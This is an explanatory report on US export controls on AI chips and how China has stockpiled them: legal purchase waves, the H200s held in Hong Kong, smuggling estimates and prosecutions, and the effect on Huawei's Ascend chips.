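# China's Stockpiling of AI Chips and Its Effect on Huawei's AI Hardware

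## AI chips, export controls and the two kinds of stockpile

The United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market. Chinese companies responded to the restrictions by buying chips in bulk while sales were legal, buying banned chips from smugglers, and renting computing power in data centres abroad. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, expanded its own Ascend line of AI chips and assembled many of them from foreign parts it had stockpiled.

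American officials and analysts disagree about how this has affected Huawei. Some think access to Nvidia's chips keeps Chinese customers from turning to Huawei. Others think Huawei can make so few chips that every import just adds to China's total. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what is inside an AI chip, because Chinese firms have stockpiled both complete chips and the parts for making them.

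### Inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, but here it means the complete packaged device. Its core components are a logic die, which does the computing, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic die, stores data and moves it in and out of the logic die. Each unit of HBM is a stack of memory dies. The stack is hard to manufacture but fits far more capacity into the same area. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, whose thousands of short connections carry much more data than a circuit board could. Packaging joins these pieces, and a failure at that stage can waste a whole set of good dies.

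A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a faster chip put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable chip of 2025, has two logic dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, which entered production in 2026, has two of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, attributes the change to yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Defects are spread evenly across a wafer (the silicon disc from which dies are cut), so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially as its area increases. Large dies are therefore expensive to make on an immature production line.

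Huawei has also economised on memory. The first version of the 950 to reach production, the 950PR, probably uses something close to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip that shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910C, but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes per second.

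Slower memory hurts some tasks more than others. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the largest models need tens of thousands of chips working in sync. These chips must constantly exchange results, and any chip waiting for data sits idle. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. It does many calculations for each byte it fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed is the main limit. In decode, the chip generates the answer piece by piece. For each piece, it must reread the model's parameters and the stored results for the text so far, so memory bandwidth is the main limit. Huawei markets the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for a second version, the 950DT, which has the same logic dies but a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

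Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the logic dies, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are leading suppliers of HBM. Huawei also designs its own chips, and its Chinese suppliers are SMIC, the country's leading chip foundry, and CXMT, its largest memory maker. Both are well behind their foreign counterparts. Export controls keep SMIC from getting the most advanced lithography machines (the tools that print circuits onto silicon). Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin generation. CXMT was not making enough HBM at the start of 2026 to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. Huawei has therefore had reason to look abroad for both of its main components, logic dies and HBM.

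### The H100-equivalent

Because AI chips differ widely in speed, analysts usually add up a country's computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates chip smuggling into China, measures speed in dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.

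The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market to stay within US limits, performs about 296 trillion, or 0.15 times as many, so 100,000 H20s equal 15,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). A 910C equals about 0.77 H100e and an Ascend 950 about half. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100e. US export rules use a closely related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

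Because H100e measures only peak arithmetic, it can be badly misleading about memory. Epoch AI values the H20s that China imported before the United States halted exports in April 2025 at around 220,000 H100e. At 0.15 H100e each, that is nearly 1.5 million physical chips. But an H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100, 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, so for decode, where bandwidth is the limit, the same shipment could do the work of well over a million H100s. The unit can also hide differences in bandwidth. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same H100e value, although one has two and a half times the bandwidth of the other.

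A chip count also leaves out networking. A thousand chips scattered across small server rooms are far less useful for training a large model than a thousand in one fast network. Huawei has put much of its effort into networking. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips into a single high-speed system, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 far faster chips.

Weaker software also leaves more of a chip's peak speed unused. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools, and Ascend chips with Huawei's younger CANN. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. The chips' specifications suggest 77 percent, and software presumably explains part of the difference. A total in H100e is thus likely to overstate the performance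 of Huawei's chips and understate the H20's value for inference.

### US controls since 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the controls. In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American tools, which cut the company off from TSMC.

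In October 2022 BIS extended its controls from one company to the whole of China. It barred the sale of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and restricted the machinery for making advanced chips. The government argued that China was using such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Outside observers describe a broader purpose. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, writes that they are meant to maximise America's lead in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, likewise describes an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, military or civilian. A policy that slows Chinese chatbots by a year would succeed by this broader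 standard but may achieve very little by the government's stated one.

BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and the changes took effect on 17 November. The new limits covered chips that Nvidia had modified to pass the 2022 test, so Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with them. The rules also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so chips for a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needed a licence too. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM sold as a separate product. Unlike a ban on Nvidia's chips, this hurt companies trying to make their own.

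The policy on finished chips then changed direction twice within a year. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then the Chinese government had its own reservations. According to Epoch AI, it later restricted H20 imports itself, and since then an American licence has not been enough to get a chip into China.

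On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, to China. JD Supra reports that the US government would take a 25 percent fee in exchange. The formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse export licences for such chips. It now decides case by case for buyers in China if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The existing bars on military users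 still apply, as does the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in the agency's press release that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule refers to maintaining technological superiority, and its conditions are supposed to keep China's computing capacity below that of the United States, which is a looser standard than denying China the chips altogether.

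Few H200s seem to have reached China so far. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let in the first deliveries, for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler has since pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia's forecast of 17 November for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

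While the rules on chip sales to China were formally loosening, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Until then, they could generally use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres legally. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also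 requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be re-exported. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept orders for advanced chips from designers they have not properly vetted.

Export controls may tighten further. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the banking committee, called for an end to any flow of advanced chips to China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

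### Finished chips and components

The finished-chip stockpile consists of complete foreign chips, mainly Nvidia's, bought ahead of need. Chinese internet companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent hold most of it. The component stockpile consists of foreign logic dies and memory for assembly into Chinese chips, and it went mainly to Huawei. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside Huawei's 910C.

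China's stockpiling can hurt Huawei's sales while increasing its output. Finished Nvidia chips in customers' data centres compete with Huawei's Ascend chips. If Tencent has enough H20s, it has less reason to order Ascend chips, and its engineers keep writing software for CUDA. But foreign logic dies and Korean HBM in Huawei's own warehouses let it make Ascend chips that it could not otherwise have made, or not as soon.

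The component stockpile also makes production statistics harder to interpret. A 910C with Taiwanese logic and Korean memory normally counts as Chinese production, so rising Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence that SMIC and CXMT were catching up.

The stockpiles of chips and components also run down differently. An H20 can work for years after it is bought, although newer chips increasingly outperform it. Huawei can use each component only once, and in Epoch AI's model it uses up its foreign parts during 2026. Components also have to suit the chip being built. Much of the remaining Samsung memory is an older type, HBM2E, which does not suit the 950DT, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to put it into more 910Cs.

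American policy can therefore increase one stockpile while restricting the other. A licence for H200s adds finished chips but gives Huawei no parts. The December 2024 memory rule restricts Huawei's supplies but doesn't affect the Nvidia chips Tencent already has. As McGuire points out, even licensed H200s contain HBM3e, a type of memory that American companies may not sell to China on its own.

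## Legal purchases before and between export bans

Chinese companies legally bought about two million foreign AI chips between 2020 and 2025, in three waves. The United States repeatedly changed the limits on which chips could be exported, and Nvidia repeatedly designed new chips that fell just within them. More recently, the Chinese government has restricted imports more tightly than US export rules have. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly being held in Hong Kong because Beijing has not let them into the mainland in bulk.

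### Why an expected ban increases purchases

A company that expects a ban risks tying up money in chips that newer ones are overtaking if it buys a year too early, and it may get none if it buys too late. Because AI chips work for years, buying early is usually the less expensive mistake for a company that would have bought them anyway. Nvidia's supply is also limited, so a company that waits may lose its place in the queue to rivals. Orders therefore bunch up before the ban. Sales in those months overstate normal demand, and the ban starts to hurt buyers only when their stock runs short.

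Buyers have usually had some warning. BIS published its October 2023 limits a month before they took effect. The H20 restriction of April 2025 came more abruptly, but by then Chinese companies had seen Washington ban exports of two sets of Nvidia chips, and in 2024 the largest had begun preparing for a third ban. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which carries Nikkei Asia's reporting, quotes an executive at a leading Chinese technology company who said that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling H20s because the chip was still legal and performed well.

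### From the A100 to the H20

ChinaTalk's April 2026 analysis, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counts these purchases chip by chip, largely using Epoch AI's data. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accounts for a small part of the total.

| Chip | Main period of legal sale | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
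| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | from 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

The October 2022 rule used two criteria, arithmetic speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia kept arithmetic speed roughly the same and slowed the connections, turning the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. Both new chips were legal to sell in China for about a year. ChinaTalk considers them barely worse than the originals and blames the design of the rule. Slower connections do matter in a large training cluster, so the H100e figure somewhat overstates the H800's performance.

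The H800 was probably the most valuable legal purchase for training. The 116,000 H800s have more than half the combined arithmetic speed of the 1.5 million H20s that followed, so a developer needs far fewer of them for the same total speed. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that many large AI models still relied on H100s and H800s bought earlier. He thought that running out of these chips could seriously hinder the training of advanced models in China.

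BIS closed this route in October 2023 with a much stricter limit on chips' computing performance. Nvidia's replacement, the H20, went on sale in the first half of 2024. It had fast memory, which the rule did not restrict. Chinese companies bought it in far larger numbers than any earlier chip, mostly for inference.

These counts are more certain than most figures about Chinese computing power because analysts can estimate Nvidia's sales from its published accounts. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so there is little doubt about where they went. The A100 is harder to count because Nvidia sold it worldwide, and analysts have to estimate China's share. That estimate accounts for most of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's total, which has a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e.

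Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor guide to where its chips go, because it is based on billing address. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but less than 2 percent by destination of the goods, according to KrASIA. Many customers centralise their invoices there.

The table's MI308X line looks doubtful. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20, yet values each one at about 0.66 H100e, against 0.15 for the H20. If the two chips have similar arithmetic speed, the total should be about 17,000 H100e lower, a difference well within the range. The total also includes chips that have since worn out or failed, which nobody outside the companies can count.

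### The H20 rush of early 2025

The clearest case of stockpiling came in the months before April 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about one million H20s in total as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May. That was roughly a year's supply, according to a person briefed on the matter. A second source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. ByteDance was among the most aggressive buyers.

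Some of this was ordinary demand. DeepSeek had become famous early that year for its cheap and capable models, and in February Tencent began building them into WeChat, its messaging app, which greatly increased its need for computing power. Tencent might have ordered more H20s even without the threat of a ban, and the reports do not show how much of the buying was due to demand and how much to fear of a ban.

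The orders are also a poor guide to how many chips arrived, because the Trump administration's licence requirement stopped shipments before Nvidia could finish filling the orders. Nikkei Asia's sources said that deliveries fell short of the million ordered and that chips worth "several billion" dollars got through. An order of $12 billion for a million chips implies about $12,000 each, so several billion dollars would buy a few hundred thousand.

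Later accounts did not clearly separate the chips requested from the chips received. In *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, Klotz retold the Nikkei story but wrote that the three companies had "reportedly accumulated" around a million H20s, the number they had requested. Asia Times put orders for the first quarter of 2025 at $12 billion to $16 billion and reported that at least one million chips had arrived before the cut-off.

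The lower figure for the rush seems more likely. ChinaTalk's total of 1.5 million covers all H20s delivered to Chinese buyers from the chip's launch until April 2025, including those delivered in the rush. If a million had arrived in the first months of 2025, only half a million would have arrived in all of 2024. That seems too few if a million was about one year's supply for just three companies, although demand may have been lower before DeepSeek's rise. Asia Times may also have meant all deliveries since 2024, in which case the reports do not conflict. Nvidia's losses also support the lower figure. It expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion in one quarter, which Klotz attributes to H20s it could no longer sell.

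The stockpile gave Chinese companies time. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business met both companies after the restriction and found them "very calm", with their plans for new data centres that year unchanged. Several market analysts cited by Asia Times expected the H20s to last about a year. Presumably they meant that growing demand would use up the spare capacity by then, since the chips would still work.

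### Beijing as a second gatekeeper

When Washington agreed in the summer of 2025 to let H20 sales resume, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the chip had played a significant part in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, according to Wccftech. Beijing did more than Congress to keep the H20 out of China, first by discouraging companies from buying it and then by restricting imports. ChinaTalk's count, made about nine months after Washington's decision, includes no H20 sales after April 2025.

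The same thing then happened with the H200, a much better chip. In October 2025 Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea and said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). That December he announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that the number of licensed buyers was still growing in July but deliveries remained negligible.

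Licensing records made public in November show how far the American side had gone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that Mast had published them under the Export Control Reform Act. Mast, who opposes the sales, argued at a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

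Companies sought permission to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

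The approvals do not show that the chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that they date from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The figure of about 880,000 chips is therefore the most that sellers could have shipped under those licences, though, like the H20 orders, it is easy to mistake for a count of deliveries.

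China's own procedure is stricter. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, must approve each H200 purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, out of concern about dependence on American technology.

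This division makes sense from Beijing's point of view because Chinese chips are hardest to substitute for Nvidia's in training, while slower chips can still do useful work in inference. It also means that the number of H200s entering China depends on decisions that American policy can allow but not force.

ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s in August, according to the Financial Times. By November, several major internet companies had each obtained about that many. If "several" means three to five, the total is 30,000 to 50,000 chips. The upper figure is about 6 percent of what the United States had approved by May and a quarter of the 200,000 that China was reportedly considering.

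### The H200s in Hong Kong

Many more of the chips have reached Hong Kong but not the mainland. On 6 November 2026 Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, awaiting shipment, while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), attributes the figure to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia and the Chinese ministries responsible did not comment.

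The number is hard to reconcile with the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the "very small quantity" of chips he described covered both Hong Kong and the mainland. If both accounts are right, almost all of the stock must have arrived in less than four months.

That is possible because Nvidia was reportedly already holding around 500,000 H200s in August, built largely for Chinese customers. Chinese regulators wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland and were steering buyers towards Hong Kong at the time. Nvidia or its distributors may have moved the chips there in the hope of a quick approval. But two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a large figure, and it is not clear who owns the chips.

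Using the chips in Hong Kong is also impractical. Tom's Hardware points out that the territory cannot supply enough electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not including the rest of the servers or the cooling. The chips add nothing to China's computing power while they stay in storage.

The stockpiled H200s could more than double the arithmetic speed that China has bought legally since 2020 if Beijing released them. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the stock comes to about 600,000 H100e. All earlier legal purchases total roughly 460,000 H100e, and the top of ChinaTalk's range is 570,000.

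The H20s already in China, however, have about twice the total memory bandwidth of the H200s still outside it. The 1.5 million H20s, at 4 terabytes per second each, total about 6 million terabytes per second, while the 600,000 H200s, at 4.8 terabytes per second each, total about 2.9 million. Decode depends on bandwidth, so the H20s provide about twice as much capacity for it. Releasing the H200s would mainly help with training, which is also the purpose for which officials have been willing to approve imports.

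Prices on the mainland suggest companies badly want the chips. By the end of October a seller was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person familiar with the matter. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain banned, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Small numbers of H200s have also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

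The tripling should be treated with some caution because it is based on an asking price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites the result of a 21 October university tender, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan. The two prices are not strictly comparable, since a complete server contains other expensive parts and the cards may be a different version. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that some buyers were paying much less than the quoted price.

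Little seems to have changed since early November. Nvidia's November forecast excludes data-centre computing in China, which suggests that the company is not counting on new sales there before the end of January. The forecast is weaker evidence about whether the chips in Hong Kong will be released, because Nvidia would earn no further revenue from any it has already sold to distributors or Chinese companies.

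### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

While waiting for H200s, Chinese companies have turned to a weaker chip that needs no special American approval. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at about $11,400 each. The card is for powerful desktop computers rather than large data-centre clusters, but it is among the best Nvidia products that Chinese companies can still buy freely. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed six million cards, according to the Reuters report carried in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

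Nvidia cannot make nearly that many cards. One source said the company expected to produce at most three million worldwide in 2027. Another said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested. If the three largest buyers' orders together are close to three million, they would receive about 150,000 to 300,000 cards at that rate.

The size of the orders may partly reflect this shortage. When a supplier fills only a fraction of each order, a customer who needs 100,000 cards has a reason to ask for a million. None of the reports says that the Chinese companies did this, but an order for twice the world's annual production doesn't reliably indicate how many cards they would buy if Nvidia could deliver them all.

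Demand for this kind of product has nonetheless grown. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, compares the new RTX Pro 5500 with the RTX 6000D, a similar card that Nvidia launched in mid-2025 to comply with American limits. Chinese companies largely avoided the RTX 6000D at the time because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has reportedly doubled. Buyers intend to use the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference.

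The first deliveries will be small. Nvidia plans to supply samples in December 2026 and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027, but it is likely to reserve much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for its far more advanced Rubin chips. By early November, the number of cards expected to reach China by early 2027 had fallen to tens of thousands, or about 1 percent of the orders, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). That figure covers only the first few months, so it does not contradict the earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards and warned investors that shortages or foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

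## Smuggled chips and how their number is estimated

Smugglers probably brought several hundred thousand H100e of restricted Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100e, well above the roughly 460,000 H100e that Chinese companies bought legally, but its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Prosecutors and journalists have found only part of the trade, and the share they have found is unknown.

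The estimates cover finished chips that physically entered China in breach of American export rules. They exclude smuggled memory for Huawei's chips, as well as computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How restricted chips reach Chinese buyers

Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips while they could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, but the October 2023 rules and the H20 restriction of April 2025 gave them much more reason. Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's hardware. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

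Most Nvidia chips pass through a server manufacturer, and often a distributor, before reaching a data centre, so a dishonest buyer can hide the final destination from the companies further up the chain. CNAS considers two routes most likely. In one, shell companies outside China buy fairly small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy much larger batches directly from server or chip makers, and send part of them on to China.

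C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, far less than the billions of dollars alleged in the largest cases.

Sellers in China can operate quite openly because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States restricts. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors. One vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. CNAS found 132 listings on three online marketplaces, and the stocks stated in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Brokers may well advertise the same servers as one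 another, or servers they do not have yet.

The buyers include universities with close ties to the Chinese defence sector, such as Tsinghua, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. WireScreen also found Chinese companies offering restricted chips to customers in Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, so some smuggled chips may not stay in China.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

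The largest case involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China from around October 2023. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had another company order far more servers than it could use or store, and that brokers then sent most of them to China.

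Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three men.

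Sun's plea leaves little doubt that a scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there, about a fifth of the alleged total, from April and May 2025. Epoch AI lists the case at its full value, about 80,000 chips, and discounts it later in the calculation. It assumes half were B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100e. If the other half count as one H100e each, the total is roughly 140,000 H100e.

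The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is much weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled and, assuming most were B200s, counts them as about 111,000 H100e.

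Chips can be missing from an inventory for innocent reasons, such as being in transit or in a warehouse. C4ADS describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show where the chips are. When Epoch AI made its estimate, the case rested on investigative reporting rather than an indictment. Congress has since taken it up, partly because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

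Epoch AI's list has ten other cases, which range from six chips to about 10,000 and together add only 30,000 H100e. In one case, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal supports the belief that about 1,800 H100s reached China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud over another alleged scheme, which involved $390 million of transactions. Epoch AI seems to list this scheme as two entries, worth $250 million and $140 million.

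The full list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the computing power, so any estimate that starts from this list depends heavily on those two cases.

### Nvidia's denial and Huang's testimony

For much of this period, Nvidia disputed that its chips were being diverted. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing sales contracts and people who knew of the deals, reported that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which retells the investigation, quotes Nvidia as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It adds that there was no evidence that Nvidia took part in or knew of the sales.

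Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, acknowledging smuggling to China for the first time (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, according to Mollman. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026)) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China.

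New evidence may explain part of the change, since the Supermicro indictment and Sun's plea both came after the 2025 denial. But that denial was already hard to defend when Nvidia made it. By June 2025, CNAS could cite six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling.

Nvidia also argued in 2025 that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition. The argument has some merit. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips and that it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair one. A smuggled H100 might therefore do less useful work over its lifetime than a legal one, particularly in training, where one failure can hold up thousands of chips. The estimates do not account for this possibility.

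### Counting from the export side

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the 282,000 H100e of chips that were allegedly diverted. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some of those chips may never have been diverted or may have gone somewhere other than China, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

Epoch AI substantially reduces the reported figures. For Supermicro, it assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 percent and a 90 percent range of 61 to 94 percent.

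The middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Three quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000. Multiplying by 80 percent for accuracy leaves about 153,000 H100e that investigators have found were smuggled into China.

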